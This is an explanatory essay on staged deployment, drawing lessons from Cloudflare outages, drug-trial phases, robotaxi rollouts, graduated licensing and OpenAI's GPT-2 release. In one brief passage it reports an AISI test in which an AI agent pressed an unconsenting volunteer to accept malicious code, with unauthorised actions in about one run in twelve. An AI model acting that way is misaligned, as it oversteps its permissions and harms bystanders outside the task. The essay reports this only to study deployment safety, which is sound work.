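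Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program. The model needs a file that lists the traits it should consider, and a database produces a new one every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions made the file list many traits twice. The software that reads the file had room for 200 traits, more than three times the usual number, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software failed. Websites that use Cloudflare showed error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

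Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the diagnosis harder. Every five minutes, the database produced a new version of the file, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, and that version went to the whole network. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Every machine had the same file at any given moment, so there was no control group. A rollout has to control the share of users who experience a change, but this one controlled only the share of database machines that received it.

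Less than three weeks later, in December 2025, Cloudflare's software had to inspect larger requests to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. Cloudflare introduced the larger size gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it, so they turned the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), for about 25 minutes the error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the traffic it handles.

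Cloudflare's engineers had used a kill switch, a control for turning off a misbehaving rule, in a way nobody had tried before. A rarely used fail-safe can thus cause a fault itself. Automated alerts arrived three minutes after the change, so a first stage of ten minutes would probably have revealed the fault, provided that it included customers with the older software. Cloudflare had promised after the November outage to release settings gradually, but it had not finished the work.

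Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that it now releases most settings changes in stages, with automatic rollback. It says this would have prevented both outages. If the software receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the software either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on which Cloudflare has judged less harmful for that service.

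A gradual rollout only partly limited the damage in an incident in February 2026, before Cloudflare had completed these changes. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks where to find them. A faulty change began to withdraw these announcements one after another. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that engineers stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Because the change was applied step by step, about three quarters of the blocks were unaffected, and a tighter check after the first few dozen might have protected nearly all of the blocks. Stopping the change didn't restore the withdrawn blocks. Some customers could restore their own, but engineers had to restore about 300 by hand, and the incident lasted just over six hours.

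In all four outages of 2024 and 2025, a file or setting that quickly reached everyone caused or triggered the failure. The companies had excluded such changes from staging because speed was useful, often for security. AI services have similar shortcuts. A developer can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions or change a safeguard classifier's threshold without releasing a new model, and either change can alter the answers every user receives within minutes.

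### Why post-mortems cannot show how many incidents staging prevents

Even if most outages come from changes that bypassed the stages, that does not by itself show that stages prevent most outages. If a company releases 90% of its changes without stages, about 90% of its outages would involve unstaged changes even if its stages caught nothing. To compare the two kinds of release, one would need the number of changes and outages for each, and the staged and unstaged changes would have to be about equally risky to begin with.

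Faults that a canary catches rarely lead to a public report, because customers hardly notice them. Two companies that each publish five post-mortems in a year can therefore look the same from outside even if their rollouts catch very different shares of faults. If engineers at one company released ten serious faults and the stages caught five, the success rate was 50%, while if engineers at the other released 500 and the stages caught 495, it was 99%.

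The companies also already knew what the fault was when they said what would have prevented each outage. It is easy to judge that a staged rollout would have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's file, because nearly every machine that loaded it would have crashed. This is harder to judge for Google's code, which did go through a staged rollout but would have shown its fault only if the right policy change had been made at the right time. Post-mortems are more useful for showing how a fault got past the stages, which can help engineers decide which other changes need a staged rollout.

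## What did medicine learn from staging human exposure?

Software engineers can usually restore the previous version after a bad release, but doctors can't take a drug back out of a patient. So drug makers have to learn as much as they can before many people take a new drug. They test it first on cells and animals, then on people in phases.

| Phase | Question | Usual number of people | What the maker needs before going on |
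|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | A range of doses without unacceptable harm |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work against the disease, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred patients | Signs of benefit and a dose worth testing further |
| 3 | Do patients do better on it than on a placebo or the existing treatment? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | A benefit that a regulator judges to outweigh the harms |
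| 4 | What happens in ordinary use? | Everyone who takes the approved drug | No further phase, but the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug |

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes the early phases of drug trials as "learning" and the late ones as "confirming". In phase 1, researchers may adjust their plans as results come in. By phase 3, they fix the dose and the measure of success in advance and randomly assign patients to treatments, so that a difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 are never approved, many because they are not effective enough.

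Phase 1 is itself divided into smaller steps, a process known as dose escalation. A small group takes a low dose, and researchers examine the results before giving the next group more. They stop when side effects become too severe or the dose reaches a preset maximum. This limits how many people a dangerous dose can harm, but a 2006 trial in London showed that such a dose can still harm a whole group.

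### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The first volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times less.

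On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in a drug trial at a private research unit on the premises of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart, from 8:00 to 9:10. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later treated the men, reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion. Blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. The drug had caused a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so many signalling molecules that they harm the body's organs. All six survived, but one spent three weeks in intensive care and had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

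The factor of 500 gave much less protection than it seemed to. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* cites later analyses that found the dose had occupied about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors. A safe first dose of a drug that activates its target typically occupies well under 10%. In the simplest model of binding, a drug at concentration $C$ occupies a share

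$$\frac{C}{C+K}$$

of its receptors, where $K$ is the concentration that occupies half of them. Occupying 90% requires $C = 9K$. A dose 500 times larger would occupy 99.98%, so the monkeys' receptors would have been only slightly fuller than the men's. To get down to 10%, TeGenero would have had to give about a eightieth of the dose it chose.

The monkeys' reaction was a poor guide to the men's. The review *Living in LALA land* reports that scientists later pointed to differences in how human and monkey cells carry CD28, and that they seem to have underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. The Royal Statistical Society recommends rating any test done before human trials on how well it measures what it is meant to measure and, separately, on how well its results carry over to people. The overall confidence should be the lower of the two ratings. A careful toxicity study in monkeys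 can score high on the first and low on the second, and so can a well-built sandbox test of an AI model that behaves differently in real use.

### Why a small group was not enough

The trial plan had 32 volunteers in four groups of eight. After the first group fell ill, the regulator suspended the trial, and the other 24 volunteers, 18 of whom would have received the drug, never took part. Staging the trial by group therefore protected the later groups, but the infusions within the first group were too close together for one man's reaction to prevent the next man's dose.

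Suppose staff treat one person every $\Delta$ minutes and the first sign of harm appears after $\tau$ minutes. In a group of $N$ people, the number treated by the time anybody could notice is about

$$\min\left(N,\; 1+\frac{\tau}{\Delta}\right)$$

Staff started an infusion every ten minutes and a headache appeared after 60 minutes, so seven men had been infused by then. The seventh, at 9:00, was the last to receive the drug. If staff had waited a day after the first man, only he would have been infused before the headache appeared. A small group limits the harm only if there is enough time between exposures for the harm to appear.

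How long to wait depends on which sign the staff would act on. With a two-hour gap, they would have seen the headaches and back pain, but a doctor might well have put these down to something minor. Blood tests could not have helped by then, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples eight hours after the infusion. A 24-hour gap would have left no doubt that the reaction was serious. Waiting 24 hours once in each of the four groups would have made the trial about four days longer.

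The gap also has to follow a dose of the real drug. If some people in the group get a placebo, the first person may receive only salt water, and researchers would then learn nothing about the drug by waiting for a reaction.

The Royal Statistical Society found that an immunologist had written to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper, saying that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but could not be excluded. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the ten-minute interval between volunteers. The Society asked for a justification of this interval in every such trial plan.

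### One person first, then wait

The British government set up an inquiry under the scientist Gordon Duff. The inquiry recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to only one person and allow enough time for a reaction before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Its final report in December 2006 made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). European regulators issued a guideline on first-in-human trials the following year.

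The European Medicines Agency revised its guidelines on first-in-human trials after a second disaster. In January 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. One volunteer died and five others went to hospital, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*. Earlier groups had taken single doses and smaller repeated doses without serious harm. The death occurred in the repeated-dose part of the trial, according to *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*. The man who died fell ill on the fifth day of dosing and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, staff gave the other five volunteers another dose.

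Waiting a day after the first volunteer's first dose would not have revealed a harm that took five days to develop. The trial did produce a warning before the last dose, but the staff did not act on it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017), which came into force in February 2018, addresses both problems:

- One person should normally receive the drug before the rest of the group, in repeated-dose trials as well as single-dose ones. Someone on placebo may be treated at the same time. Researchers call this sentinel dosing.
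- The waiting time should depend on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are. Reviewers then check the first person's results before anyone else is treated.
- In trials with healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused stops the dosing, as do two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group.
- If a serious safety problem emerges, the company must inform investigators and participants before the next planned dose.

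The guideline also changes how researchers choose the first dose. They should estimate the largest dose that does animals no harm and also the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, using human cells for the second estimate where possible. The guideline suggests a slow infusion for some drugs because staff can stop it partway through. Researchers may lengthen the review between doses if new data justify it, but they need the regulator's permission to shorten it.

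These rules are sensible, but it is hard to measure whether they save lives. At the *EUFEMED London Conference 2017*, Jan de Hoon reported 12 deaths in phase 1 trials worldwide over 50 years, five of them possibly due to the drug. He put the risk at one death per 500,000 participants. At a rate of five deaths in 50 years, a decade has a 37% chance of passing without one, even if nothing has changed. A decade without such deaths after 2018 would therefore be weak evidence that the revised guideline works.

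### What the phases miss

Regulators continue to learn about a drug after approving it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. For 32% of them, a new safety problem led to official action after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 actions over a median of 11.7 years: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety announcements.

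Only about one in 74 approved drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the figures don't mean that a third were too dangerous to sell. A new warning often lets doctors keep using a drug on the right patients. The figures do show that phase 4 finds many harms that the first three phases missed, but not how many remain undiscovered.

Most of the main trials behind drug approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to researchers cited in The Hospitalist. If 500 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about one in 170, by the rule of three. At that rate, the drug would harm about 6,000 of a million later users.

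Trial patients also differ from the people who later take the drug. Trials often exclude pregnant women, people with several illnesses and people who take certain other medicines. If a new heart drug is dangerous only when taken with a common antibiotic, and the trial excluded people taking that antibiotic, a larger trial with the same rules would miss the danger too.

Some harms also take time to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than those given to people, and a pilot study that treated 43 patients for two or four weeks showed no liver damage. In a longer trial, one patient's liver began to fail in the 13th week. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage because the drug had already built up in their cells. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with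 a liver transplant.

Downing and colleagues found more safety actions for biological medicines, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety actions as the rest. This suggests that the length of a review is a poor measure of how careful it was, but it doesn't justify rushing reviews, because the drugs reviewed most quickly may have had the clearest evidence.

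### Testing AI like a medicine

Several people have proposed similar phases for AI. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt argued that a US agency should keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended applying lessons from the FDA to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers would have to satisfy a regulator at several points, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model after release.

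Medical AI already goes through similar stages. Early on, there is a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the system's output. Then a few doctors use its advice on real patients, and a 2022 guideline, DECIDE-AI, lists what researchers should report about that step. A randomised trial can follow. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers assigned women who came for breast screening to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading supported by AI. The first results came out in 2023 and covered about 80,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read. This is much stronger evidence than a score on stored images because it compares what happened to similar groups of women. However, it applies to one narrow task, and the researchers needed years more to find out how many cancers each method had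 missed.

A regulator that approves a medical AI system also has to decide how to handle later improvements. If every change needed a new application, makers would either leave known faults in place or spend much of their time on paperwork. The FDA therefore lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a maker can then make the authorised changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the future changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

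For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it for new cameras. The plan could require testing the new version on 2,000 photographs it has never processed, and allow its release only if it finds at least 90% of the cases that need a specialist. A version that finds 88% could not be released. If the maker wants the program to detect a different disease, it has to apply again. Under the European rules for drug trials, researchers similarly set the conditions for a higher dose beforehand and need permission for anything outside them. In both cases, the people under pressure to continue cannot quietly lower the standard after seeing the results.

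This suits a program that does a single task. But a new version of a general chatbot may differ from the last in how it answers questions about law, writes software and gives medical advice, and its developer can't list all these changes in advance.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An approved drug stays the same, so a phase 3 trial remains informative for decades. A trial that followed Fable 5 users for six months from its release would have ended after two newer versions had appeared. A developer could test each version for less time, but would then miss the slow harms that long trials are meant to find.

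Patients also have no reason to search for ways to make a drug more harmful. People do misuse medicines, but a trick posted online does not change a drug's chemistry. With an AI model, one published way around its safeguards can make the low rate of harm measured in a trial out of date.

Most of a drug's harm falls on the person who takes it, who can be told the risks and refuse. The men at Northwick Park, for example, had signed up for a trial. Antibiotic resistance is an exception because it also harms other people. With AI, harm falls on other people much more often. During AISI's test in July 2026, an AI agent pressed a software volunteer who had not signed up for the test to accept malicious code.

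Drug researchers also raise the dose in a few people before giving a chosen dose to many. An AI developer usually gives even its first users the model at nearly full strength and then adds more users. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of a dose is what the system may do by itself. An email agent could at first only read messages, then write drafts, and finally send them, with a review before each step. A developer that did this with a small group before adding users would be copying phase 1 trials more closely than one that only started with 1% of customers.

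Sentinel dosing works best when a harm is common. All six men who received TGN1412 became ill, so dosing one man first would have been enough to reveal the danger. In AISI's test, only about one run in 12 included unauthorised actions. If the testers had stopped after five runs and read every record, they would have had about a 35% chance of seeing at least one case. AI developers therefore need more first exposures than drug researchers do, and they also need to pause to examine them.

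Developers also have advantages. They can record every use of a system, while drug regulators depend heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. A popular service can also be used as many times in an hour as a drug is in years of trials. And a developer that runs the software on its own machines can withdraw it within minutes. For harms that end when the software stops, such a developer can reasonably accept a larger first stage than a drug maker could. But slow harms, such as a dependence on a chatbot that develops over six months, still take as long to appear.

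## Has staged deployment made self-driving cars safer?

Driverless taxis probably have the best safety figures of any AI system in everyday public use. US operators must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The largest operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. Police records provide a similar measure for human drivers. Chatbots have no such human baseline, because nobody counts how often people give each other bad advice.

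### California's permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV has three permits:

- testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary
- testing without a driver, with a remote link to an employee
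- deployment, which lets the company offer the cars to the public

The commission adds its own steps. A company in its pilot programme can carry passengers but needs a further permit to charge them.

Companies also limit where and when their cars drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. When Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, its cars could carry paying passengers only in part of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. Waymo let its employees ride on freeways for almost two years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

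Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the fleet would need about 14 million miles without one. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so it would need about 250 million miles without a death. The early stages of deployment can therefore reveal that a car is much worse than human drivers, but they can't show that it is better at avoiding the worst crashes.

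### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers did the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025, and compares the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with human crashes in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

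By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in five cities. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its human benchmark of 3.77. The rate includes every injury crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault. About half of these crashes were rear-end collisions, for which the reduction was only 48%.

The benchmark depends on several choices. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often busier and more dangerous. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. These choices change the percentage, but the advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were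 more than five times too high.

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 55. This implies about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and any error in the benchmark would add to this uncertainty.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, provided an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than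 human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, but with only 64 crashes, chance alone makes the plausible range about 60% to 76%.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, in a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports.

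Some critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower and its injury claims 90% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But the people driving those recent cars could still be tired or drunk, and Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

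According to Infobae, Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. Waymo's figures leave out the cars that blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, unless those cars also crashed. The comparison also excludes freeways, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out.

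One test of staging is whether the crash rate rose as Waymo expanded. Waymo mostly pools all its miles and software versions, but comparing two editions of its figures allows a rough check. Waymo had reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. Over the roughly 100 million miles it added by June 2026, the rate was about 0.6. The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at about three, while the benchmark predicted about 20 more. The count may rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. Still, these figures show no sign that faster growth brought more injury crashes per mile.

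### The school buses

Some dangerous faults do not appear in crash statistics. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its own buses. By early December it had found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 20 times since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

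Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025. Twenty cases in that distance would be about one per 500,000 miles. At that rate, by the rule of three, a trial of 1.5 million miles would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Waymo drove far more than that before it expanded to Austin. But somebody also had to notice the cases, and because the cars didn't hit anyone, there was no crash to report. It took cameras on the buses to reveal how often this happened.

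Violations continued after Waymo's first fix. On 5 November the company assured the district that it had updated the software, but Transport Topics quotes a letter from the district's lawyer that lists five later violations. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo refused and said that its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025). In December it recalled 3,067 cars for the software update, which it had already installed. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

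Human error caused one of the later violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote employee in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, says that five other vehicles passed the bus too. Waymo claimed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. That may be true, but testing it would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

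In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day in one city if it had stayed off the roads at school times. That seems a small loss in return for time to check the second fix, given that children were at risk and the first fix had just failed.

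Because freeways were a separate step in Waymo's deployment, the company could withdraw from them and keep its city service running. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. It later resumed, but in November California barred its cars from freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways across the US. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from cars entering closed lanes, and that it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

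### How fast Waymo, Cruise and Tesla expanded

The three companies moved at different speeds. IIHS gives the dates of Waymo's launches, and eWeek and Infobae give its numbers of rides.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public rides with nobody in the driver's seat | Phoenix, 2020 | San Francisco, 2022 | Austin, June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Expansion | San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, Austin in 2024; 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 250,000 in April 2025 and over 500,000 in 2026 | From about 30 cars, at night and in part of one city, to 950 cars and several cities in 16 months | A larger service area within weeks; first rides without an employee in the car in January 2026 |
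| What happened | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers; recalls over school buses and freeways | California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 | No published driverless mileage from which to calculate a crash rate |

Cruise had warnings before October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in the crash that ended its service. In August, the Public Utilities Commission had let Cruise charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

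Slower growth would have helped only if Cruise had used the extra time to find the fault in its software, for instance by simulating collisions in which a pedestrian ends up under the car. If Cruise had expanded half as fast, it would have driven fewer miles by that October and probably would not have had this crash yet, but the software would have made the same mistake whenever the situation arose.

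Tesla began in Texas, which at the time did not require permits like California's. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The companies also worked in different cities and years, and each chose its own pace. A company with better software can safely expand sooner, and a cautious company may also test more thoroughly before putting cars on the road. Because the three companies differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of staging.

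Missing data weaken the evidence further. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, but Cruise did not disclose the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which can be done without mileage. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show which company crashes most often per mile.

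### Graduated licences for young drivers

Governments also license human drivers in stages, and researchers do have comparison groups for those programs. New Zealand introduced the first full system of graduated licensing in 1987, and US states followed from the mid-1990s. A learner first drives with an experienced adult. In the intermediate stage, the new driver may drive alone but usually not late at night or with several young passengers, because teenagers have more crashes in those conditions. The final stage is a full licence.

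A 2011 systematic review for Cochrane by Kelly Russell and colleagues found 34 studies of 21 graduated driver licensing programmes, mostly in the US and Canada. None of the governments had assigned the rules to drivers at random, so the researchers compared crash rates before and after a law. Many used older drivers to adjust for changes that affected everyone, such as safer cars or higher fuel prices. After this adjustment, crashes per 16-year-old fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies. Injury crashes fell by a median of 21%, with a range of 2% to 46%.

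These rates count all 16-year-olds, including those who don't drive. If the rules make 16-year-olds drive 20% fewer miles, crashes will fall by about 20% even if nobody drives any better. Fewer crashes are a benefit, but the figures don't show that those who drove became safer drivers.

Graduated licensing for teenage drivers may not reduce fatal crashes overall once the years after the restrictions end are counted. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall compared fatal crashes across US states from 1986 to 2007. Under the stronger programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower for 16-year-old drivers than without graduated licensing, but 12% higher for 18-year-olds. For all drivers aged 16 to 19, it was 3% lower, with a confidence interval from 8% lower to 3% higher.

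In an invented example, if 16-year-olds had been involved in 100 fatal crashes and 18-year-olds in 200, 16-year-olds would now be involved in 26 fewer and 18-year-olds in 24 more, so the total would barely change. In many states the staged licensing rules ended at 18, so some teenagers may have waited until then and started driving without any stages. Others may have followed the rules but had too little practice at night or with passengers. The study could not determine which explanation was right.

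New Jersey, by contrast, applies its stages to new drivers up to age 21. Allan Williams and colleagues reported in 2010 that crash rates there fell among 17-year-olds and did not rise among 18-year-olds. This suggests that exempting older beginners explains part of the problem elsewhere, although the evidence comes from only one state.

There is fairly strong evidence from young drivers that limiting exposure reduces harm while the limits apply. Whether the reduction lasts depends on what drivers learn in the meantime, and driverless cars are less comparable to teenagers in this respect. Each teenager has to learn separately and keeps that experience, whereas a robotaxi fleet shares one program, so engineers can use what they learn from one car's failure to improve thousands of cars within days. A bad update can spread just as quickly, and after an update, millions of safe miles with the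 older version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Restrictions on teenage drivers and on self-driving cars may both postpone crashes instead of preventing them. Limits on night driving give teenagers less practice at night, and a company that keeps its cars off freeways learns little about how they handle freeway construction. Waymo had years of good results on city streets before its cars began to enter closed freeway lanes. To find such a fault before carrying passengers there, a company has to test its cars on the next kind of road with safety drivers while the restriction is still in force, and seek out construction sites instead of waiting for the cars to come across them.

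## How have AI laboratories staged their releases?

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019. Because it was giving people copies of the model to keep, it could not withdraw them the way Waymo could take its own cars off the freeways.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model that continued text a user began, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest during 2019. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in February, versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

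*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. The delay gave it time to study each version before publishing the next. It also gave other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. OpenAI developed the plan gradually. At first it simply withheld the full model, and it adopted the term "staged release" in May, MIT Technology Review reported. Some AI researchers thought the caution sensible, while others called it a publicity stunt.

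The method relied on larger models being better at the same things, so that researchers could partly predict what the next version could do by testing a smaller one. Four universities and institutes studied the models, including the full version before its release, under a legal agreement or through a secure connection. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

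That average probably understates what the full version added. Solaiman and colleagues report that the full version improved on the 774-million-parameter version mainly in its best outputs, and someone writing propaganda can generate 25 stories and use only the best two.

Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained copies of GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and the copies produced propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full version with about 95% accuracy, but it had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. If the error rate is the same for human and machine text, a website with a million human posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at 95% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%.

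OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns before. It found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted much of the discussion. The company acknowledged that forums reveal little about skilled groups, such as state agencies.

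By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published the full version to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

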